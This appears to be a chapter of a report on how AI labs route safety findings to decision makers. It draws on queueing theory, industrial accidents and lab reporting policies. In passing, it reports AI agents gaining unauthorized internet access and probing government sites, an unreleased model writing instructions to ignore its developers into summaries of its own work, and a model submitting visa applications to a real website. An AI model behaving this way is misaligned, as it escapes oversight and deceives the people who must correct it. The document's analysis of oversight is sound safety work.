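Suppose one team reviews every finding and can handle 10 a week on average. Findings arrive at random, and review times vary, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has simple formulas for this case. If *λ* findings arrive each week and the team can handle *μ*, the average time from a finding's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) weeks. The chance that a finding takes longer than *t* weeks is *e* to the power −(*μ* − *λ*)*t*, where *e* is about 2.718.

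| Findings a week | Capacity a week | Share of time the team is busy | Average time to clear a finding | Longer than one week | Longer than two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 14% | 2% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 95% | 2 weeks | 61% | 37% |
| 9.5 | 12 | 79% | 0.4 weeks | 8% | 1% |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a week, the average time quadruples. The team can still keep up on average, but it can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one. If five extra findings arrive together, a team with room for two more a week catches up in two and a half weeks, while a team with room for only half a finding more a week needs ten weeks.

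A red-teamer sends her report to the review team a week before a launch. If the team is busy 95% of the time, there is a 61% chance it won't finish reviewing the report in time. Hiring enough reviewers to handle 12 findings a week cuts this to 8%, but they will have nothing to review about a fifth of the time. A manager looking for savings can see those idle hours much more easily than the late reviews they prevent.

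The queue is unrealistic in several ways, and most of them make it too optimistic. Findings at an AI lab arrive in bursts, because most testing happens shortly before a launch. If 30 arrive in the last week, a team that handles 10 a week needs three weeks to clear them, however quiet the previous month was. Fixes also need checking. If one review in five leads to another review of the same finding, 8 new findings a week become 10 reviews, which is the team's whole capacity, and the backlog has no stable average. Reviewers also have different specialties, so a finding that needs a biologist has to wait for one even if a linguist is free.

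The formulas also assume the queue has had time to settle. If a team starts with no backlog and runs at 95% of its capacity, delays would take more than a year to get close to the two-week average. By then, the managers who cut the team may have been credited with lowering costs and moved to other jobs.

Sorting findings by urgency makes the queue less dangerous. If one of the 9.5 findings that arrive each week is serious, and the team drops everything else for it, serious findings take about half a working day on average. The average for the rest rises only from 2 weeks to 2.2. But somebody has to recognize which findings are serious. If her manager labels the Yoruba report a translation problem, it waits with the rest.

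A review can also finish on time and then wait for a decision. *A Dynamic Comparison of Organization Design Alternatives* (Ohta, Montes and Yamamoto, 1995) uses a queueing model of Galbraith's four strategies that includes the delay managers add. By the paper's formula, an executive office that is busy 45% of the time under calm conditions has fewer than one matter in hand on average. If every task produces an exception, the office is busy 90% of the time and has nine matters in hand on average. Letting department managers take three-quarters of those decisions lowers the average to about 0.3. The paper also assumes that overloaded managers make more mistakes, which the formula leaves out. An AI lab that hires more reviewers may gain little if all their conclusions wait for the same busy executive.

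### Too little slack and too much

People in a hurry may ignore a problem before it enters a queue. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. The groups were small, and helping a stranger differs from following up a test result, but a red-teamer with 300 prompts to finish by Friday has a similar reason not to investigate six odd answers.

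In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?*, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that those with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with little or a lot. They measured slack by asking managers how much output would suffer if a department lost 10% of its staff's time, or 10% of its budget, to something unrelated. They argued that people with too little slack can't experiment, while people with too much lose the discipline to drop weak projects.

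Nohria and Gulati measured innovation, not safety, so their study can't show how many reviewers an AI lab should hire. But the queue suggests a similar limit to how much spare capacity helps. When 9.5 findings arrive each week, raising capacity from 10 a week to 12 saves an average of eight working days per finding. Raising it from 12 to 20 saves only another day and a half, and leaves the team idle more than half the time. A safety team with unlimited time can also end up with the kind of undisciplined project Nohria and Gulati describe, where it keeps testing a harmless oddity because nobody has to decide that it is harmless.

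Companies under pressure seem more likely to cut too much. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT explained why in 2001. If a plant spends less time on maintenance and training, its output rises immediately, while its equipment and skills decline slowly. The cut looks like a success for months or years, so managers are tempted to repeat it.

### Texas City

An explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours while none flowed out. The tower overflowed, and the liquid escaped through a vent stack and caught fire.

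The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found in its 2007 final report that BP had ordered a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed costs after merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. BP then challenged them to cut another 25% for 2005. The refinery's central training staff had shrunk from 28 people to eight. On the day of the explosion, one control-room operator was responsible for three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. An instrument wrongly showed the level in the tower falling. An operator with more time might have compared the flow into the tower with the flow out, though the two figures were on different screens.

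Two months before the explosion, consultants the refinery had hired to survey its safety culture told managers that workers blamed accidents on production pressure, lack of time and understaffing.

The board concluded that cost cutting and production pressure had impaired safety, but it also found problems that more operators would not have fixed, such as broken instruments, poor procedures and temporary offices too close to the unit. A separate panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five US refineries and found that BP had not always provided the resources that safety required. The panel could not establish whether the company had ever deliberately withheld them to save money. That uncertainty makes the case more relevant to AI labs, because it suggests that executives can use up a safety margin without anyone deciding to, since each cut can look safe to a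 manager who sees only part of the plant.

### Short testing schedules in 2024 and 2025

Reports of rushed testing at OpenAI go back at least to GPT-4o, which the company announced in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said they had been sufficient but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

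In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers were given days to evaluate models, where they had once had months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

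Automation can help with questions that testers already know how to ask. It can run the English pathogen prompts in minutes, and Yoruba versions too if someone thinks to include them. It does less to reduce the time people need to think of new questions. METR, which had early access to OpenAI's o3 model that spring, said it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

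### What OpenAI did with its pauses

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff used the time to harden OpenAI's research environments, test them with attacks, and extend monitoring. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers studied smaller ones. Many other projects also stayed paused until they met the new security standard, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research among the projects waiting to resume.

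OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and the company had little to spare. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Computing power used to check a model can't serve customers, so executives see every day what the company gives up by setting it aside for checks.

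OpenAI also introduced a rule that gives staff extra time to investigate only when they need it. If monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Once it is paused, they can investigate for as long as they like without the danger growing. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue while its meaning was unclear. Under this rule, the default would have been to stop it.

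The rule will also stop some harmless work. If checking a false alarm takes 20 minutes on average, and the times vary as they do in the queue above, about 22% of false alarms will take longer than the half-hour limit to check. Staff who get tired of these interruptions may start to call alarms false too quickly, so the rule needs enough investigators as well as a time limit.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This condition is better than a fixed date, because a two-week pause can end with the problem unsolved. But OpenAI itself decided when it was confident enough. It had resumed training by late October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier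 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the September pause, OpenAI also postponed a release over concerns its own researchers had raised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Here a finding did reach someone who could act on it, and it got the time it needed. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary launches, because OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due at the White House, when looking careful was unusually valuable.

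### Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting period

In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress on capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

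By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total suggests that a lot of work had gone undone for lack of time, though it doesn't show how serious the issues were. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it closer to slack in Galbraith's sense than OpenAI's pauses were.

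Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development so much that people lose control of it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Critics calculated that neither version would slow AI development by much, although Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, and the later start to pretraining by only two or three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day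 waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so their similar result is not independent support. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher about Amodei's plan. He had earlier compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

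A wait that barely slows the industry could still allow time to review a particular finding. The red-teamer needs someone to review her report before the company starts relying on the model, and that depends on the reviewers' capacity as well as the length of the wait. In the queue above, a team that receives 8 findings a week leaves about 2% unfinished after 14 days. A team that receives 9.5 a week leaves 37% unfinished after 14 days and needs about 60 days to get down to 1%. Anthropic could therefore get much of the review benefit of the longer wait by hiring more reviewers.

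Extra reviewers help less with problems that take a long time to discover. If a dangerous capability is found only after two months of testing, as reportedly happened with GPT-4, a 14-day wait will end long before there is anything to review. Anthropic's wait also restricts only research on future models, so the company could still use the new model for other work. Nor does the wait require safety staff to spend the 14 days testing.

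### What a delay costs

Suppose a week's delay to the chatbot would cost the company $20 million, and launching with a dangerous gap in the filter would cause $1 billion of harm. If a week is enough to find out whether the gap is real and fix it, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real gap exceeds 2%. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the delay saves it money only when that chance exceeds 20%. This invented example shows why a company can weigh its own costs carefully and still wait less than the public would want.

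Competition means a developer can lose more by waiting, because customers may go to a rival and not come back. Anthropic's 14 days fell short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended, and The Straits Times linked the gap to pressure from investors. If every developer waited equally long, each would lose less. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals, but Siddiqui noted that agreement might be hard to reach. A law would solve part of this problem by making domestic rivals wait too.

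It would not bind foreign ones. Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as objecting that Amodei's approach to regulation would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Trump made a similar point in September, telling reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Fortune replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. This is a weak answer to the worry about China, because restaurants are not competing in a race that one could win permanently.

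Sacks is right that testing can produce long queues, but they are avoidable. A regulator running at 95% of its capacity will keep developers waiting, but with a fifth more staff it mostly won't. The point about China is harder to dismiss. Lifland accepts that America's lead is too short for the years of slowdown he thinks safety requires, and concludes that the two countries need an agreement. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. A lab deciding whether to give reviewers another week doesn't have to settle this argument, because a week is small compared with what either side thinks is at stake.

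### Time without authority

Several of the organizations in earlier sections had plenty of time. Babcock & Wilcox had months to answer Hallman's question, General Motors had years to replace a switch, and Thiokol's managers used their half hour in private to overrule their engineers. A sceptic could conclude that spare time and capacity change nothing unless someone is able and willing to act.

This is right about slack alone, but authority alone is also not enough. Suppose the executive would act on half of the serious findings reviewed before a launch. If the team finishes 39% of reviews within a week, as it does with 9.5 arrivals a week and a capacity of 10, about 20% of findings change the launch. If she acted on every reviewed finding, this would rise to 39%. Adding two reviews a week to the team's capacity instead would raise it to 46%, though extra capacity would make no difference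 if she never acted.

Some arrangements provide both time and capacity. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff get time to investigate a possible danger without first having to persuade anyone that it is real. The safety documentation that OpenAI wants for frontier training runs would work similarly, although the company describes fully rigorous safety cases as something to build towards. In both cases the work doesn't proceed until the evidence is ready, so a slow review delays the company but doesn't reduce safety.

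Slack in a launch schedule is easy to lose. If the launch manager controls the two free weeks between the last test and the release, late features will probably use them up before a red-teamer has written to anyone about a finding. If the head of biological safety controlled those weeks instead, the launch manager would have to ask her for each day.

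## What do dedicated reporting systems add?

So far, the red-teamer's report on the Yoruba safeguard exists only as an e-mail to one project manager. If he is ill that week, nobody else will know to look for it. A dedicated reporting system is a formal tool or procedure for recording findings, sending them upward and tracking the response. It would give her report a number, a date and a place where others can find it.

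### What a working system contains

Reports must be easy to file, because a contractor with 300 prompts to finish won't fill in a four-page form about six of them. She should be able to send the transcripts with one sentence about what worries her. Somebody then triages the report, ranking it by how much harm the problem could do and how soon someone must make a decision that depends on it. The report also needs a named owner and a deadline. Hallman's question at Babcock & Wilcox went unanswered because it had neither.

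The executive needs something shorter than the transcripts, and a standard format makes it harder to leave out the awkward parts. A good summary might say that the pathogen filter let through full answers to 6 of 20 questions in Yoruba, that no biologist has checked whether the answers are accurate, and that nobody has tested the filter in 30 other supported languages. It would also say that the launch is on Tuesday, and that the biology team wants to block such questions until then but the language team disagrees. If a manager left out the untested languages to play the problem down, the executive would see a blank line in the summary.

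Hospitals provide some evidence that standard formats help. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine hospitals that had taught junior doctors to hand over patients in a set order, starting with how ill each patient was. The doctor taking over had to repeat the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The hospitals introduced other training at the same time and the study had no comparison group, so the format may explain only part of the improvement.

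The owner's answer should go into the record and back to the red-teamer, who may not report the next problem if she never hears what happened to this one.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

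The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years.

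NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule by accident can also avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they reported it to NASA within 10 days. This immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations or a lack of competence, and a pilot loses it for five years after the FAA finds that they broke a rule. Within those limits, a pilot who has made a mistake is better off reporting it.

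Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports and alert whoever can deal with an urgent hazard, such as an airport or a manufacturer. NASA can't force the recipients to act. It also can't tell from voluntary reports how common a problem is, because people who know about the immunity have more reason to report.

A large collection of safety data can also go unused. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board soon found 15,214 occasions in existing data, covering just over three years, when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these cases they were much closer. The FAA could have discovered the pattern at any time, but it had not moved the helicopter route.

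An AI lab could copy NASA's separation by sending the red-teamer's report to someone with no say over her next contract. Limited immunity would also suit the mistakes that let models out of their test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's models' unauthorized internet access in three incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside organization's evaluation environment. An engineer who realizes they have made an error like this should have more to gain from reporting it than from quietly correcting it.

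### How nuclear plants grade and close a report

US nuclear plants have to find and correct safety-related faults promptly. For a significant fault, they also have to establish the cause, prevent a repeat and inform the appropriate managers. Each plant does this through a corrective action programme. Anyone on site can write a "condition report" about anything from a leaking valve to a missing label, and a plant typically collects several thousand a year.

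A control-room supervisor first checks whether the affected equipment can still do its job and whether the plant must notify the regulator. A committee from several departments, which usually meets every working day, then grades the report and assigns an owner and a due date. Details vary by plant, but the grades work roughly as follows.

| Grade | Example | What the plant does before closing the report |
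|---|---|---|
| High | A safety system fails in a way that could happen again | A team looks for the root cause, often within about a month, and managers approve the fix; someone later checks that it worked |
| Medium | A pump fails two routine tests | The owner identifies the likely cause and corrects it |
| Low | A valve has lost its label | Staff replace the label and keep the report so that they can look for trends |

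The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors read new condition reports and follow up on some of them. A larger team occasionally examines the whole programme and asks staff whether they would hesitate to raise a safety concern.

The Yoruba finding would probably get a high grade in such a system because of the harm a pathogen could cause. The launch manager would have at most one vote on the grade, and the report would stay open until someone found out why the filter failed.

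### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized water.

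The plant had a corrective action programme, and its staff had reported many of the signs. Boric acid had repeatedly fouled the air coolers in the reactor building. Rust-coloured particles had clogged radiation monitor filters so badly that staff were changing them every day or two instead of the usual once a month. In 2000, workers found rusty deposits of acid on the lid itself. They washed off part of the deposits before the plant restarted, and the cleaning was entered in the work record as having gone as planned.

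Staff therefore did enough to close each report, such as cleaning the coolers and changing the filters, but for years nobody found out where the rust was coming from. The plant's owner later blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum the rules required. The regulator had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and its task force found that inspectors had also failed to put together what they knew. The plant stayed shut for two years.

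Davis-Besse weakens the case for a shared log as a remedy for what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. A log could have contained the message board in May, the scanning in June and the outage in July as three closed entries. Someone must also be assigned to read the entries together and have the authority to reopen them.

### OpenAI's two routes

In early September 2026, after news of more misbehaviour by its agents, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, OpenAI published a procedure and descriptions of six incidents. Any employee may now flag a suspected case of misalignment, which the safety and alignment teams review. The case then goes onto one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

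| Track | Target for telling the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve other organizations | No fixed target |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, and legal or security obligations may delay the details. If reviewers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership.

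The procedure sets these targets for informing the public but none for informing whoever approves a launch, although a senior manager will probably read a report before the company publishes it. A model could also launch within the twelve business days. The cases most likely to be serious, such as a break-in at another company, will usually go onto the track without a target. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) quotes an analyst who called the procedure a step in the right direction but noted that it remains "internal and voluntary".

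Time targets also start running only when somebody notices a problem. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If both are right, at least one incident went unnoticed for about five months.

The contract red-teamer may not be able to use this procedure, since she is not an employee and a weak filter is not clearly misalignment. She would do better with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers anyone who provides services to the company and mentions gaps in red-teaming and launch processes. She can report anonymously and still exchange messages with the Compliance team, which tracks every concern. The team consults specialists and can send the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory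 Group or the board's safety committee. Its stated goal is to answer the question she has, whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

However, the policy is weak on speed. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30. It sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns, and 30 days would be far too slow in launch week anyway. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. But it found no way to appeal the outcome of a report and no published measure of how well the system works.

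OpenAI's guidelines for training runs go further. Staff must reportedly respond to a priority alert within a set time, or the run pauses automatically. This would not have helped on 27 June, because the on-call staff did respond to the alert. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents did during training and tests, and employees could ask to see the originals during an investigation.

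After an incident, OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", according to its Frontier Governance Framework. Nuclear plant operators have less choice about whether to review a significant fault.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for reporting potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that the anonymous line runs on an outside company's software and seems to be open to research partners and evaluation organizations as well as employees.

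A red-teamer working for such an organization could therefore probably use the line, but only if her finding suggested that Anthropic had broken its own policy. If nobody had promised that the filter would work in Yoruba, she would need another channel. The forum is a natural place to ask for tests in more languages, but relying on it is risky when somebody has to settle the problem by Tuesday.

Google DeepMind's published procedure starts with a test score. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* quotes the company's 2025 commitment that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council will review and approve the response. This ensures that senior people see a bad score, but it doesn't specify which council is responsible. Like Amazon's rule, it also doesn't cover findings that have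 no threshold. As of January 2026, according to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published policies on how staff can raise concerns, though they may well have internal ones.

### Safety cases as a format for findings

A safety case can make it easier to see which claim a finding challenges. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use these structured arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. If the developer's argument includes the claim that the filter blocks dangerous questions about pathogens in every supported language, the red-teamer can attach her six transcripts to that claim. Whoever wrote the claim then has to answer her or change it.

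The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. With this structure, a tester who found a model hiding an ability could say which claim the finding weakened, and a reader could see how much of the argument depended on that claim.

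Findings can also go unnoticed in a safety case. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer when it presented the work as complete. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

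An AI lab's staff may make the same assumption about a model that resembles the last one. Putting the number of open and unclassified hazards on the first page would be a simple protection, because an executive who sees "70% unresolved" can ask for an explanation without understanding fuel pipes or pathogens. The "dissent report" that OpenAI wants for each training run should also help if its author has time to read the evidence.

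### The arithmetic of triage

A system that makes reporting easy will attract more reports than people can read, especially if automated monitors also file them. Suppose a lab gets 1,000 reports a month and 10 of them matter. An AI filter catches 90% of the important ones and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. Reviewers then get about 59 reports, of which 9 are important and about 50 (0.05 × 990) are not.

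The filter removes 94% of the reading and loses one important flag a month. The table compares it with three other hypothetical filters.

| Important flags caught | Others wrongly passed | Flags sent up each month | Flags sent up each week | Important flags lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 208 | 48 | 1 |
| 90% | 5% | 59 | 14 | 12 |
| 90% | 2% | 29 | 7 | 12 |
| 70% | 1% | 17 | 4 | 36 |

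The reviewing team in the earlier queueing example could handle 10 reports a week, but the original filter would still send it more than that. If the lab made the filter stricter until the team could keep up, it could lose 36 important flags a year without anyone noticing. Hiring more reviewers or improving the filter would cost more, but either would avoid this loss.

Filtering may also make human reviewers more accurate by making important flags less rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If reviewers of safety flags behaved similarly, they would find about 7 of the 10 important flags among the original 1,000. They would find between 7 and 8 among the filtered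 59, even though the filter had lost one. Reading a report is not much like searching a picture, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The average also doesn't show which flags the filter loses. A filter trained on past reports will probably do worst on new kinds of problem, so it might miss every failure in Yoruba even if it catches every one in English. Checking a random sample of rejected flags reveals such gaps slowly. If one of the roughly 940 flags rejected each month is important, a person who rereads 50 of them a month has only about an even chance of finding an important one in a year.

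### What AI filters and summaries can lose

Developers already use AI for some of this work. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how OpenAI has one of its models monitor its internal coding agents. OpenAI also uses "AI judges" to search past conversations in which users' mood got worse, determine whether ChatGPT caused it, and group the results by theme. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who run their own agents, warns that a flag only means somebody should review what the agent did, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

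An AI summary can lose a caveat as easily as a manager can. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Many summaries turned a limited result into a general one, and AI summaries were nearly five times as likely to do this as human ones. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Today's models are much more capable and may do better, so a lab should test the one it uses. This error is dangerous in safety reporting because "we tested the filter properly only in English" could reach an executive as "the filter works".

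Summaries pose a further difficulty when an AI model writes about its own behaviour. In one of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model had put instructions to ignore its developers into summaries of its own work. The company found 27 such summaries. The model wrote them for its own later use, not to brief an executive. Even so, a lab would be unwise to let a model write the only account of its own behaviour, and a closely related model may share its faults.

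The easiest safeguard is to show the red-teamer the summary of her report before it goes to executives. She would notice at once that it left out Yoruba. The summary should also link to the original transcripts, so that an executive who doubts it can check them.

### Testing whether the path works

A company can measure how long findings take to reach a decision maker if it records when the event happened, when somebody noticed it, when a decision maker received the report and when the reporter got an answer. Otherwise it can't tell slow detection from slow reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website in May and August. Anthropic disclosed the submissions in October. Without the dates in between, outsiders can't tell how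 long each step took.

The delivery times of the slowest findings are more informative than the average. If nine reports each take a day to arrive and one takes 50 days, the average is about six days, which describes none of them. The share of findings answered before the launch is also useful, but managers can raise it by closing reports too early, as happened at Davis-Besse. An auditor should therefore reopen a few closed reports and check whether the problems are gone.

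A company can also plant fake findings as a test. Airports similarly use software that inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images screeners see. Undercover testers have also tried to get banned items past US airport screeners, and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results that leaked in 2015.

The head of internal audit at an AI lab could give a red-teamer an invented but realistic failure to report, then check whether it reached the executive with its caveats intact. If 18 of 20 planted findings arrived, the true delivery rate would plausibly be between 68% and 99%, an imprecise estimate but much better than none. The auditor would have to reveal each test before anyone delayed a launch because of it, and too many tests could lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another exercise. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring tested whether the company would detect misbehaviour,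 while planted findings would test whether reports of a problem reach executives after it is detected.

Staff surveys can reveal findings that never entered the system. Researchers have studied for decades whether "safety climate", meaning employees' shared view of how much their organization values safety, predicts accidents. In a 2006 review, Sharon Clarke found that the link was weak overall, and reliable only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues found a stronger link, a correlation of about −0.4, when they averaged views across a work group. But in 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organization's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. So some of the link may exist because people think worse of their employer's safety after somebody gets hurt.

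Most of these studies counted workplace injuries, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. A 2014 study by Stephanie Morrow and colleagues is closer to the problem an AI lab faces. It compared survey answers from 2,876 employees at 63 US nuclear sites with each site's safety performance. Sites with better answers tended to do better on several measures in the same year, but there was weaker evidence that the answers predicted later performance.

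A survey is therefore a reasonable way to find a team where reports are getting stuck, but it is poor at forecasting a catastrophe. Asking "Have you seen a serious finding go unanswered this year?" would probably be more useful than asking "Does the company value safety?", because a manager can follow up on the answers. Someone should also be responsible for acting on the results by a set date, since BP's managers at Texas City had worrying survey results before the explosion there.

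## What happens when leaders are told and go ahead anyway?

Suppose the reporting system works, and the executive gets the red-teamer's six transcripts four days before the launch, with a note that nobody has tested the filter in 30 other languages. She reads everything, asks the biologists two questions and launches the chatbot on Tuesday anyway. OpenAI's executives similarly kept to the testing schedule after reading two employees' e-mails about monitoring.

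### Accepting a risk or dismissing a warning

An executive accepts a risk when she understands the warning, weighs it against the reasons for going ahead and takes responsibility for the result. She dismisses the warning when she goes ahead without answering it, but customers see only the launch and can't tell which she did.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer recommended against launching the space shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the fuel tank's foam. They noted their objection on the flight certificate. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two objectors agreed that the crew could get home safely. Griffin also thought a long delay would force NASA to rush the station's completion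 before the shuttles retired in 2010.

Discovery returned safely, but this doesn't prove Griffin right, since shuttles with damaged O-rings had returned safely too. Still, anyone could see who had objected, what they feared and why Griffin disagreed. Others could also check his main reason by asking how long the station could support a stranded crew.

An outsider would need a similar record to judge the Yoruba decision. It should quote the red-teamer's warning and state what evidence the executive had seen, why she rejected the warning and what would change her mind. The executive should sign and date it before the launch, because it is easy to think of a good reason afterwards. Instead of "Risk noted and accepted", she should write something the red-teamer can test, such as "A second filter blocked all 200 Yoruba prompts on Friday, and we will switch the feature off if it starts missing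 them".

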